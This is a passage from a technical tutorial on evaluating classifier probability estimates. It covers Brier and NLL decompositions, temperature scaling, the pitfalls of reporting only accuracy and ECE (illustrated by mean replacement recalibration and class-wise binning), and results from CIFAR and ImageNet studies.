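| Loss from image to scene | Better images |
| Remaining noise | Nothing, given this description of the scene |

"Irreducible" loss is therefore irreducible only relative to the information in the input. On CIFAR-10, some of it would disappear if the classifier received the original photographs instead of 32-by-32 versions.

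The scheme does not add a new way to measure the terms. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a much stronger reference model in place of the true probabilities. The estimated grouping loss is then only as accurate as that model.

### Estimating the components by isotonic regression

With two classes, the standard way to estimate the components without choosing bins is isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve to the outcomes. It sorts the cases by predicted probability and starts with each outcome, 0 or 1, as its own fitted value. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average, repeating this until the values never decrease.

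| Prediction | Outcome | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The two-class Brier score is 0.162 for the predictions, 0.100 for the fitted values and 0.240 for the base rate of 60%. Miscalibration is therefore 0.162 − 0.100 = 0.062, discrimination is 0.240 − 0.100 = 0.140, and uncertainty is 0.240. Miscalibration and discrimination can't be negative, because keeping the predictions unchanged and always predicting the base rate are both non-decreasing functions, so the best non-decreasing fit scores at least as well as either. Miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty also equals the Brier score exactly. With ordinary bins it may not, as Siegert explains, because the usual formula replaces each prediction with the average of its bin and so decomposes the score of a slightly different forecast.

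Five cases are far too few, and the fitted values of 0 and 1 show a weakness of the method, which fits the curve to the same outcomes it then scores. It therefore tends to overestimate both miscalibration and discrimination. Fitting the curve on separate data removes this bias but introduces the opposite one, and the components can then be negative.

With more than two classes, predicted distributions have no natural order along which to fit a single curve. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) fits one curve per class, treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and adds up the resulting ten or hundred Brier decompositions. The fitted probabilities for an image then need not sum to one, and the miscalibration term measures only class-wise calibration. The probabilities can be rescaled to sum to one to target full calibration, but the result is no longer the best fit of its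 kind.

Resin applied the class-wise version to seven networks, trained with either the Brier score or focal loss, a variant of NLL. These are the averages before recalibration, with the Brier score summed over classes.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 0.006 | 0.828 | 0.900 | 0.078 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.5% | 0.039 | 0.702 | 0.990 | 0.327 |

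Miscalibration makes up only about 8% of the total score on CIFAR-10 and 12% on CIFAR-100. Most of the difference between the two benchmarks comes from discrimination. Resin used the same decomposition to re-examine a published claim in favour of histogram binning, and found that the method improved calibration but made discrimination much worse.

The method gets worse as the number of classes grows, because each curve has fewer positive cases to learn from. Chidambaram and Ge fitted isotonic regression on 10,000 ImageNet images, about ten per class, and tested it on 40,000 others. The accuracy of a Vision Transformer fell from 85.1% to 83.8%, and its Brier score rose from 0.227 to 0.241. Its NLL became infinite because the fitted curves gave some correct classes a probability of zero, which makes the miscalibration term impossible to estimate. Adding up class-wise decompositions would not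 give the components of NLL either, since NLL does not split by class. With many classes, a recalibration function with few parameters is the safer way to estimate the components of NLL.

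## Comparing models before and after temperature scaling

Recalibration can change how two classifiers rank by NLL, because it lowers the NLL of a badly calibrated classifier a lot and that of a well-calibrated one hardly at all. Temperature scaling is the usual method for this comparison because it has one parameter and works with any number of classes. Researchers disagree about whether to compare models before or after temperature scaling.

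### Fitting the temperature

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 makes the predicted distribution more even, and one below 1 makes it more extreme. We choose $T$ to minimize NLL on labelled images that the network did not train on. Training images would give the wrong value, because a large network's overconfidence does not show on them.

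The search is easy because the NLL is a convex function of $\beta = 1/T$, with no false minima. Its slope is

$$\frac{d\,\text{NLL}}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Bigl(\sum_k p_{nk} z_{nk} - z_{n,y_n}\Bigr).$$

The first term in the brackets is the logit expected under the classifier's own probabilities, and the second is the logit of the correct class. At the best temperature the two are equal on average. If the correct classes have lower logits than expected, the classifier is overconfident and $T$ has to rise. Berta and colleagues, in the 2025 paper on early stopping, find where the slope is zero by repeatedly halving an interval. Their program was faster than the existing ones they tested and reached an equal or lower test loss. A grid search also works. *Lev-3B* (2026), which describes a small model for decisions about log data, tries 121 temperatures between 0.25 and 4.

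Temperature scaling does not need the original logits. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the logit minus a constant that all classes share, and subtracting such a constant does not change the softmax output. Anyone with a model's probabilities for every class can therefore apply temperature scaling exactly, apart from rounding error.

Temperature scaling leaves the predicted classes and the discrimination unchanged, but with three or more classes it can change which of two images has the higher confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with logits of (−2, −3, −3) for the first image and (0, −0.1, −3) for the second. Their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512 at $T = 1$, but 0.411 and 0.428 at $T = 3$, so a person who checks the least confident image first would start with the first image instead of the second. Such reversals should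 be rare in practice.

### A, B and C at different temperatures

A's top logit is 6.79 above its other logits, and B's is 4.39 above. Dividing A's logits by 6.79/4.39, or about 1.55, therefore turns A's predicted distributions into B's. A's best temperature is also 1.55, because it lowers A's confidence from 0.99 to 0.90, which matches its accuracy. B and C are already calibrated, so their best temperature is 1.

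| Classifier | NLL at $T = 1$ | NLL at $T = 1.55$ | Best $T$ | NLL at best $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.689 | 0.545 | 1.55 | **0.545** |
| B | 0.545 | 0.706 | 1 | **0.545** |
| C | 0.403 | 0.477 | 1 | **0.403** |

B looks clearly better than A at $T = 1$, but A looks better by a slightly larger margin at $T = 1.55$. The two models are equally bad at separating easy images from hard ones, so neither gap reflects a difference in that ability. When each uses its own best temperature, they tie, and C is still ahead.

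A single temperature cannot correct every kind of miscalibration. For the version of C that has a confidence of 0.94 instead of 0.54 on its 200 harder images, the best temperature is about 1.37, which lowers NLL from 0.530 to 0.465. Correcting the harder and easier images separately would lower it to 0.403. The single temperature leaves the harder images overconfident, with a confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 54%, and makes the easier ones underconfident, with a confidence of 0.94 and an accuracy of 99%.

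### The argument for comparing at the best temperature

In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers should compare log-likelihoods only at each model's optimal temperature. The log-likelihood is minus the NLL, so higher is better. The temperature a network learns in training can be far from optimal for new images, and comparing models at poor temperatures can produce an arbitrary ranking. They call the log-likelihood at the optimal temperature the calibrated log-likelihood.

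Their clearest case involves deep ensembles, which average the predicted distributions of several networks trained from different random starts. On ImageNet, they gave each ResNet-50 in the ensemble its own randomly cropped and flipped copy of the test image. This raised accuracy but worsened the raw log-likelihood, because the extreme crops moved the ensemble away from a nearly optimal temperature. After temperature scaling, the ensemble with the altered images had the better log-likelihood too. Milder crops avoided the problem, but the extreme crops gave much better results after recalibration.

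Comparing models at their best temperatures also reduced the measured advantage of Bayesian neural networks, which average predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. Several approximate Bayesian methods had better log-likelihoods than ordinary networks at $T = 1$, but at the best temperatures the ordinary networks matched three of the four methods in most cases. Much of the apparent benefit of these methods therefore came from a better temperature, which fitting a single number also provides.

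Ashukha and colleagues used the calibrated log-likelihood to estimate how many independently trained networks would match each averaging method. Most methods needed dozens of predictions per image to match an ensemble of a few networks.

They report that the calibrated log-likelihood has a weakness, which is that it closely tracks accuracy. Across their models, its correlation with accuracy was above 0.95, compared with above 0.86 for the raw log-likelihood. Scaling removes much of the miscalibration, so the calibrated score mostly reflects discrimination, which tends to improve along with accuracy. A model with a higher calibrated log-likelihood may therefore only be making fewer mistakes. But even if the correlation is high across weak and strong models, models of similar accuracy, such as B and C, can still differ in calibrated log-likelihood.

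### Test-time cross-validation

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have a training set and a test set but no third set for fitting a temperature. Researchers could hold back some training images, but the resulting networks would not be comparable with published ones that trained on all 50,000. They could instead fit $T$ on half of the test set and score the other half. That gives an unbiased estimate, but a noisier one, since it uses fewer images. Ashukha and colleagues reduce the noise by reusing the halves:

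1. Divide the test images at random into two equal halves.
2. Fit $T$ on the first half and compute the scores on the second half with that $T$.
3. Swap the halves, so that the second half supplies $T$ and the first half supplies the scores.
4. Do this for five random divisions and average the results.

Every image contributes to the scores, with a temperature chosen without using that image's label. Averaging removes only the noise that comes from how the images are divided. The result still depends on which 10,000 images are in the test set and on the seeds used to train the networks.

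Fitting $T$ on the whole test set and scoring the same images would leak label information into the score, because the temperature would partly fit chance patterns in those images. Suppose A gets 890 of 1,000 new images right, instead of the expected 900. Fitting the temperature to them would bring its confidence to 0.89, and its NLL on those images would be about 0.0005 lower than at the true best temperature. As a rule of thumb, fitting one parameter lowers the average NLL on the $N$ fitted images by about $1/(2N)$. This is 0.00005 for 10,000 images, so the leak is negligible for NLL with a single temperature.

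The leak matters more for calibration error. A's ECE on the 1,000 images would be zero however many it got right, because the fitted confidence would always equal the accuracy. With a temperature fitted on another 1,000 images, the measured ECE would average about 0.011. The leak also grows with the number of parameters. Matrix scaling, which replaces $T$ with a full matrix of weights and one offset per class, has 110 parameters for ten classes and 10,100 for 100 classes. CIFAR-100 has fewer test images than that, so scoring the model on the same images used to fit the parameters would be meaningless.

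### How much of a new method's gain is temperature?

The same question applies to recent Bayesian methods. In *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, David (2025) makes many slightly altered copies of one trained network's weights and averages their predictions. Laplace methods sample weights from a bell-shaped distribution around the trained ones. The table gives averages over five training runs on CIFAR-100.

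| Method | Accuracy | NLL | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 74.3% | 1.040 | 0.370 | 0.096 |
| Ordinary network, temperature-scaled | 74.3% | 0.960 | 0.355 | 0.028 |
| Earlier Laplace method of the same rank | 74.3% | 0.985 | 0.358 | 0.041 |
| David's method | 74.4% | 0.951 | 0.353 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 77.9% | 0.805 | 0.308 | 0.017 |

David's method lowers the NLL by 0.089, and temperature scaling alone lowers it by 0.080, about 90% as much. The earlier Laplace method improves on the raw network but is worse than the temperature-scaled network, so its apparent advantage depends on the baseline. David concludes that scaling explains most of the gain in NLL and Brier score.

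The new method keeps a clearer advantage in ECE, 0.013 against 0.028. Its top-label calibration is better with equal-width bins, equal-mass bins and a test without bins. Temperature scaling has a slightly better class-wise ECE, so the claim of better calibration depends on the kind of calibration the reader cares about. The comparison also isn't fully even, because the deep ensemble did not get its own temperature, while David's method used held-out images to choose how far the altered weights should spread.

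### Choosing when to stop training

Temperature scaling also affects which version of a network researchers should keep. Many keep the one from the epoch with the lowest NLL on held-out images. Berta and colleagues found that this epoch was best for neither calibration nor refinement. They therefore propose fitting a temperature after every epoch and keeping the version with the lowest held-out NLL after scaling, an approach they call "refine, then calibrate". Researchers who follow the usual rule discard later versions that separate the classes better, because those versions are overconfident, which a fitted temperature would correct.

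They tested the rule with an 18-layer ResNet and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They trained each network ten times on each benchmark and held back 10% of the training images. Scaling the network from the epoch with the lowest raw NLL clearly improved the test NLL. Following the rule and choosing the epoch by the scaled NLL improved it further, and did so more consistently than choosing by accuracy. The size of the effect on images depended on the learning-rate schedule and regularisation strength. They also tested the rule on 196 tabular datasets. It helped on most of those with at least 10,000 rows, but results were noisier on small or easy datasets.

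In their simple model with two bell-shaped classes, a single temperature can remove all the miscalibration because temperature scaling changes only the length of the weight vector. If one class is more common, the correction also needs an added constant. Real networks may not behave this neatly, as the overconfident version of C illustrates.

### Recalibration that lowers ECE and raises NLL

Some recalibration methods can do more harm than temperature scaling. Zhao, Zhan and Shen (2026), in *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, fitted several methods on 5,000 held-out images. The table compares two of them with the raw probabilities, for a ResNet-50 on the CIFAR benchmarks and a ResNet-152 on ImageNet.

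| Benchmark | Measure | Raw | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ECE, equal-width bins | 3.09% | 1.69% | 0.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ECE, equal-mass bins | 3.09% | 1.54% | 2.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | NLL | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | ECE, equal-width bins | 11.88% | 4.67% | 5.92% |
| CIFAR-100 | NLL | 0.98 | 0.91 | 2.40 |
| ImageNet | ECE, equal-width bins | 12.83% | 2.77% | 5.62% |
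| ImageNet | NLL | 0.87 | 0.75 | 3.49 |

On CIFAR-10, histogram binning has the lowest ECE with equal-width bins but doubles the NLL. With equal-mass bins, its ECE is also higher than that of temperature scaling. The NLL is probably high for the same reason isotonic regression failed on ImageNet. A class that never occurred in some bin of the held-out data gets a probability at or near zero in that bin.

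Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a similar conflict between two calibration measures in *h-calibration*, which compared 20 earlier methods on 15 tasks. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, histogram binning lowered the class-wise calibration error from 0.052 to 0.032 but raised an estimate of the full calibration error from 0.022 to 0.052. Temperature scaling lowered the class-wise error to 0.029 and the estimate of the full error to 0.014.

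Huang and colleagues treat NLL only as a reference because proper scores mix calibration with discrimination. That objection is sound when the scores come from different classifiers, but Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalArena* that it does not apply to one classifier before and after recalibration. Recalibrating the predicted distribution cannot improve refinement, so if the score falls by 0.03, miscalibration has fallen by at least 0.03. Any loss of refinement rightly counts against the recalibration method.

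Huang and colleagues also tuned separate versions of their own method for top-label error, class-wise error and NLL. Its good results on the three measures may therefore come from three different sets of probabilities, and a user can deploy only one set.

CalArena covers nearly 2,000 model-dataset combinations and ranks methods by how much they improve the Brier score. Binning methods did well on 15-bin ECE but often had worse Brier scores than the raw probabilities. On 20 image tasks with more than two classes, the raw probabilities beat fewer than 20% of the competing methods, so recalibration usually helped. On the 832 two-class tasks with older models for tabular data, the raw probabilities beat about half of the methods, and the best method beat about 60%. Recalibration therefore matters much more for neural image classifiers than for the older tabular models.

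In CalArena, a regularised form of matrix scaling ranked first on average for tasks with more than two classes, ahead of temperature scaling. Plain matrix scaling hardly improved on a single temperature because it overfitted. Zhao and colleagues lowered the NLL on CIFAR-100 to 0.79, against 0.91 with temperature scaling, by passing every logit through one learned curve. The NLL at the best temperature can therefore still include a good deal of miscalibration. However, some of Zhao and colleagues' extra gain may come from better discrimination, because their curve uses the overall level of the logits, which the softmax removes from the predicted distribution.

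### Raw scores or recalibrated scores?

The argument for comparing raw scores is that they describe the model people receive. A user may have no labelled data for fitting a temperature, or may not know that the probabilities need correcting. A training method that gives good probabilities without scaling saves users that work, but comparing models at their best temperatures hides this advantage. *Lev-3B* takes the raw-score approach, reporting its main results at $T = 1$ and the fitted temperature as a separate diagnostic, fitted on data that share no source examples with the training or evaluation data.

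Raw scores are also safer under distribution shift, when the test data differ from the training data, because nobody has labels from the new conditions in advance. David tested this on CIFAR-100-C, which adds 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to the CIFAR-100 test images. A temperature fitted only on clean images lowered the NLL on corrupted images from 2.776 to 2.390 and the ECE from 0.234 to 0.118, still about four times the ECE of 0.028 on clean images. David's method had a lower NLL than temperature scaling on clean images but a higher one on corrupted images (2.464 against 2.390). Fitting a new temperature to the corrupted test images would lower the NLL further, but no user could have made that correction beforehand.

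The argument for comparing models after temperature scaling is that scaling requires only one parameter and a few thousand labelled images. If a new method beats an ordinary network only when the ordinary network is unscaled, the improvement does not justify extra training or dozens of predictions per image. This argument is convincing for research that compares training or ensemble methods on data similar to the training set, where a temperature-scaled ordinary network should always be among the baselines. It is weaker for a released model whose users will not recalibrate its probabilities.

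Papers can report the NLL before and after temperature scaling, along with the fitted temperature $T$, with almost no extra work. The difference between the two NLLs estimates how much miscalibration a single temperature can remove, and $T$ is above 1 for an overconfident model and below 1 for an underconfident one. A's NLL falls from 0.689 to 0.545 with $T = 1.55$, so A is overconfident, and correcting this only brings it level with B.

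## Wrong conclusions from accuracy and calibration error alone

Many papers on calibration report little besides accuracy and ECE. Neither metric measures how well the confidences separate likely mistakes from likely correct answers. A recalibration method can therefore leave accuracy unchanged and bring ECE close to zero while removing all the information in the confidences about individual images. Readers who look only at these two metrics will wrongly conclude that the method improved the model.

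### Mean replacement recalibration

Chidambaram and Ge built such a method on purpose and called it mean replacement recalibration. It works in three steps:

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on held-out labelled images.
2. For every new image, keep the predicted class but replace its confidence with that accuracy.
3. Divide the remaining probability equally among the other classes.

Accuracy can't change, because the method never alters the predicted class. All test images now have the same confidence, which is the accuracy on the held-out images. They therefore fall in one bin, and ECE is the difference between the held-out accuracy and the test accuracy. If both sets come from the same source, these accuracies differ only by chance, and the gap tends to shrink as the sets grow. This happens however good the original probabilities were.

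They tried the method on a widely used vision transformer, with 10,000 ImageNet images held out and 40,000 for testing.

| Treatment | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14% | 9.42% | 0.6535 | 0.2273 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 0.5683 | 0.2195 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14% | 0.18% | 1.4466 | 0.2751 |

(The paper multiplies every value by 100, so it prints the last NLL as 144.66.) A reader who saw only accuracy and ECE would conclude that mean replacement is far better than temperature scaling. SmoothECE and ECE with adaptive bins would lead to the same conclusion, since both are also 0.18% for mean replacement. But mean replacement more than doubles the NLL, while temperature scaling lowers it by 13%.

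The NLL after mean replacement depends only on the accuracy and the number of classes. A right prediction adds $-\ln 0.8514 = 0.161$, and a wrong one adds $-\ln(0.1486/999) = 8.81$. The average is 0.8514 × 0.161 + 0.1486 × 8.81 = 1.447, which matches the table. The new probabilities therefore contain no information about an image beyond its predicted class. Part of the increase probably comes from the third step, which gives every other class, even plausible ones, a probability of 0.00015. A version that kept the network's own proportions among the other classes would be harder to detect from the NLL.

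The result also holds for networks other than the vision transformer. On three other ImageNet networks, mean replacement brought ECE to between 0.07% and 0.28% and roughly doubled the NLL. For a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 4.15% to 0.72% and NLL from 0.292 to 0.219. Mean replacement gave a lower ECE of 0.34% but a higher NLL of 0.385. With 8,000 test images, the difference in ECE between the two methods could easily be due to chance, but the difference in NLL is too large for that.

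The overconfident version of classifier C, with a confidence of 0.94 on its harder images, shows how far the two scores can diverge.

| Treatment | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.530 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.09 | 0.465 |
| Mean replacement | 0 | 0.545 |

Mean replacement ranks first on ECE and temperature scaling ranks last, but the order is reversed on NLL. Temperature scaling raises the ECE slightly here because a single temperature cannot correct both groups of images. Mean replacement turns this classifier into B.

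A very accurate classifier can get a low ECE without held-out data. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that uniformly high confidence is enough. A classifier that is 98% accurate and always reports a confidence of 1 has an infinite NLL, but its ECE is 2%, lower than the 3.09% of the uncorrected ResNet-50 that Zhao and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10.

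### What papers report, and what to report instead

Chidambaram and Ge list influential papers, each cited at least 100 times, that rely mainly or entirely on accuracy and ECE. Guo and colleagues reported ECE in their main results and put the NLL tables in the appendix. Minderer and colleagues focused on how accuracy and ECE vary together across model families. Thulasidasan and colleagues (2019) led others to study mixup (training on blends of two images and their labels) as a way to improve calibration, but reported only accuracy, ECE and a related measure of overconfidence. Two papers on ensembles, by Zhang and colleagues (2020) and Wen and colleagues (2021), reported accuracy, ECE and variants of ECE. Early work on the calibration of language models, by Jiang and colleagues (2020) and Desai and Durrett (2020), reported only accuracy and ECE.

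The list is a selection, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is. Chidambaram and Ge object that a reader of such a paper cannot rule out a trivial explanation for a lower ECE. They do not dispute the papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed.

They recommend reporting accuracy, the full value of a proper score, and the miscalibration term of that score. They prefer the score that the network minimised in training, and they accept the top-label version of the miscalibration term. These numbers make mean replacement easy to spot, because the miscalibration term falls to about zero while the full score gets worse.

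They also propose the calibration-sharpness diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence and adds a band around the curve. At each confidence, the band's width is the average score there minus the top-label miscalibration penalty, scaled by how many predictions have that confidence. Mean replacement appears as a single confidence with a very wide band. The diagram also shows how the confidences are distributed, which mattered when they compared histogram binning with isotonic regression. Reliability diagrams made histogram binning look badly calibrated near a confidence of 0.2, but it made almost no predictions there, and its real weakness was the wider band. The curve depends on a smoothing width, and they found that widths above about 0.1 can change which method looks best calibrated.

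Another check is the area under the ROC curve for telling right predictions from wrong ones. It is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong prediction in which the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for A and B, as for any classifier with constant confidence, and 0.90 for C. Chidambaram and Ge prefer proper scores because they take just as little computation and cover the probabilities of all the classes.

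### A dispute over class-wise binning

Mean replacement is a deliberate trick, but a method proposed in earnest can have a similar effect. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) studies histogram binning applied to one class at a time. For the class "cat", the method sorts the held-out images by their probability of cat, divides them into bins of equal size, and replaces each image's probability of cat with the share of cats in its bin. Once every class has been binned, the probabilities for one image may not sum to one, so most researchers then divide them by their sum. Gupta and Ramdas proposed leaving that step out.

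They judged the proposal by class-wise ECE on four kinds of network and both CIFAR benchmarks. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, class-wise ECE was 0.0046 before recalibration, 0.0042 after temperature scaling, 0.0050 after binning with the division and 0.0028 after binning without it. Binning without the division was best or tied for best in all eight comparisons, which they called "one of our most striking findings". They also have a theoretical reason to leave out the division, because their proof that binning gives calibrated probabilities no longer holds once the division changes those probabilities.

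Resin took the same networks' published predictions and computed accuracy and the Brier decomposition as well. The table gives averages over seven networks, with the Brier score summed over the classes. (For CIFAR-10, Resin prints averages over the ten classes times 100, so 0.781 and 1.832 there are 0.078 and 0.183 here.)

| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
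|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 95.1% | 0.0063 | 0.828 | 0.078 |
| CIFAR-10 | Binning, no division | 89.0% | 0.0009 | 0.718 | 0.183 |
| CIFAR-10 | Binning, with division | 89.0% | 0.0070 | 0.783 | 0.124 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed isotonic regression | 95.0% | 0.0047 | 0.828 | 0.076 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 77.5% | 0.039 | 0.702 | 0.327 |
| CIFAR-100 | Binning, no division | 48.3% | 0.003 | 0.128 | 0.865 |
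| CIFAR-100 | Binning, with division | 48.3% | 0.036 | 0.494 | 0.532 |
| CIFAR-100 | Smoothed isotonic regression | 77.3% | 0.033 | 0.703 | 0.320 |

Binning without the division has the lowest class-wise miscalibration, as Gupta and Ramdas reported, but it more than doubles the Brier score and the number of mistakes on both benchmarks. We could have detected this problem from accuracy alone, which is not possible for mean replacement.

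The damage comes from the size of the bins. Gupta and Ramdas used 5,000 held-out images and 15 bins, so each bin holds about 333 images. On CIFAR-10, about 500 of the 5,000 are cats. Even if the network ranks every cat above every other image, the top bin holds 333 cats, and the second holds the remaining 167 and 166 other images. Every image in the second bin then gets a cat probability of 0.5, whether the network had given it 0.99 or 0.01. That is calibrated, since half of them are cats, but an image can be in the second bin for both "cat" and "dog", and then both classes get 0.5 and the probabilities no longer distinguish them. Even with a perfect ranking in every class, the Brier score would be 10 × (1/15) × 0.25 = 0.167, close to the 0.183 that Resin measured.

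CIFAR-100 is worse because only about 50 held-out images belong to each class. The top bin for a class then contains at most 15% true members, and each image is in the top bin of 6.7 classes on average. The same calculation gives a Brier score of 0.85, and the measured score is 0.865. Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-based Binning*, had already explained that binning loses accuracy because several classes can end up with the same value. They note that adding bins is a poor remedy because each bin then has fewer images from which to estimate a frequency.

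Resin also objects that class probabilities that do not sum to one are hard to interpret or act on. With the perfect ranking above, a CIFAR-100 image in the top bin of only one class would get 0.15 for that class and zero for the other 99. Resin's second decomposition, which aims at full calibration, puts the miscalibration of binning without the division at 0.060 on CIFAR-10 and 0.331 on CIFAR-100, instead of 0.0009 and 0.003. Patel and colleagues defend leaving out the division, arguing that the method has already split the task into separate yes-or-no questions. This is reasonable for a user who only asks "is it a cat?", but even that user gets a coarser answer than before because class-wise discrimination also fell.

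Other methods avoid most of the loss. Isotonic regression also merges predictions, but it chooses the groups from the data, and Resin's smoothed version draws straight lines between the groups so that different predictions stay different. After the division, this version had the lowest Brier score on both benchmarks and preserved discrimination, though its improvement over the uncorrected networks was small (0.078 to 0.076 on CIFAR-10). Patel and colleagues keep binning but place the bin edges to preserve the most information about the label, which makes the bins narrow where the leading classes are close. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reformulates the task so that histogram binning leaves accuracy unchanged.

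Resin's criticism does not apply to the other method that Gupta and Ramdas proposed, which keeps the predicted class and bins only its confidence, separately for each predicted class, so accuracy does not change. The method is meant to satisfy a stricter condition than the one ECE measures. For example, 60% of the images predicted to be cats with a confidence of 0.6 should be cats. Gupta and Ramdas describe two equally common kinds of patient, for whom a model predicts different diseases, each with a probability of 0.6. The prediction is right for 20% of the first kind and all of the second. ECE is zero because the average accuracy is 60%, but the calibration error for each predicted disease is 0.4.

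A paper that reports this stricter error on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 gives readers more information than one that reports ordinary ECE. However, the stricter error would not reveal mean replacement, because replacing each confidence with the held-out accuracy for the predicted class would also reduce that error to about zero.

### NLL without accuracy or calibration error

Reporting only NLL causes a different problem. NLL falls by 0.144 from A to B and by 0.142 from B to C, so the two gains look alike, but recalibration could have produced the first but not the second. ECE distinguishes the two gains because it falls only from A to B.

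A classifier can also lower its NLL by getting more images right. A new classifier that is right on 931 of 1,000 images, with a confidence of 0.931 every time, has the same NLL as C, 0.403, and the same ECE, zero. If the user must accept every answer, the new classifier is better, with 69 mistakes against C's 100. If a person can check images at a cost of 1 each and each uncaught mistake costs 20, C is better, with a total cost of 360 against 1,000. Readers can't see any difference between the two classifiers in a report that gives NLL and ECE but not accuracy.

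In *Multi-Head Multi-Loss Model Calibration*, Galdran, Verjans and colleagues (2023) trained a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, on endoscopy images with 23 classes. Mixup lowered its NLL from 0.380 to 0.355 and its ECE from 5.81% to 2.11%, but accuracy also fell, from 90.07% to 89.23%. On microscope images of colon tissue, label smoothing (training towards slightly softened labels) cut a ResNet-50's ECE from 5.79% to 2.55%. Only ECE improved, as accuracy dropped from 80.71% to 74.81% and NLL rose from 0.535 to 0.643.

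Galdran and colleagues report accuracy, ECE and NLL together, along with each method's average rank over the three. The separate numbers are more useful than the average. In the ImageNet table above, an average rank would place mean replacement ahead of the untreated network, since the two tie on accuracy and mean replacement has lower ECE.

*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which tested models on pulse signals from optical sensors, warns that overconfident predictions can yield a lower NLL. This is true when the overconfident model also discriminates better. For example, the overconfident model C has an NLL of 0.530, against 0.545 for the calibrated model B. However, inflating a calibrated model's probabilities would not improve its expected NLL on new data, because NLL is strictly proper.

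### Accuracy and NLL without the direction of the error

Accuracy and NLL together don't show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. A is overconfident, with 90% accuracy and an NLL of 0.689. An underconfident classifier that is also 90% accurate but always reports a confidence of 0.672 has the same NLL. When a mistake costs 20, A's user checks nothing and pays 2,000, while the other classifier's user checks everything and pays 1,000. When a mistake costs 5, both users do the same as before, but A's user pays 500 and the other still pays 1,000. A user who knew that both classifiers are right 90% of the time would check everything in the first case and pay 1,000, and check nothing in the second and pay 500.

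ECE gives the size of each error, 0.09 and 0.228, but not its direction. Here, the average confidence minus the accuracy gives both, +0.09 for A and −0.228 for the other classifier. The fitted temperature also shows the direction, since it is above 1 for A (1.55) and below 1 for the other (0.66). In the ImageNet experiment, temperature scaling raised the vision transformer's confidences, so the network was underconfident. A reader who saw only its ECE of 9.42% might assume it was overconfident, the more familiar error.

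### Why ECE is still worth reporting

A user who acts on a stated confidence needs it to be right. Gupta and Ramdas describe a cancer model that gives a 95% probability of the most severe grade, which would lead a doctor to suggest invasive treatment. The doctor needs to know whether 5% or 20% of the patients who get that suggestion are less ill. The doctor can't tell this from NLL, and the model with the less reliable percentages can have the lower NLL, as the overconfident C does compared with B.

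ECE is also easy to interpret. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes ECE's main advantage as lying between 0 and 1 and often being more intuitive than proper scores. A's ECE of 0.09 is an average gap of nine percentage points between confidence and accuracy, whereas its NLL of 0.689 means little without another classifier to compare it with. These are good reasons to report ECE, but they do not justify ranking methods by it.

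Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, similarly describe a variant of mean replacement as "absurd" but still treat a very high ECE as a sign of poor probabilities. Their experiments with ensembles show that choosing a method by ECE can mislead. Applying a temperature to each network before averaging was the second-best method overall on their other measures, but one of the worst on ECE. A likely reason is that averaging calibrated forecasts makes the result underconfident, and fitting one more temperature to the average might correct much of this.

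*RCProb* (2026), which extracts readable rules from ensembles of decision trees, reports log loss and the Brier score alongside calibration error because uninformative probabilities can have a small calibration error. The table uses the invented classifiers to show what each pair of measures leaves out.

| Reported pair | What it leaves open | Example with equal values | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
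| Accuracy and ECE | Whether confidence separates likely mistakes from safe answers | B and C: 90% and 0 | NLL or the Brier score |
| NLL and ECE | How often the predicted class is right | C and the classifier that always reports 0.931: 0.403 and 0 | Accuracy |
| Accuracy and NLL | Whether the probabilities are miscalibrated, and in which direction | A and the classifier that always reports 0.672: 90% and 0.689 | ECE for the size, average confidence minus accuracy for the direction |

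## Variation between training seeds and test sets

A network's scores depend on its training seed and the images in the test set. If we train ten networks with different seeds and test them on the same images, we can measure how much the scores vary between seeds, and averaging the scores reduces the effect of that variation. But adding seeds doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of test images, because every network is tested on the same ones.

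### Lucky seeds

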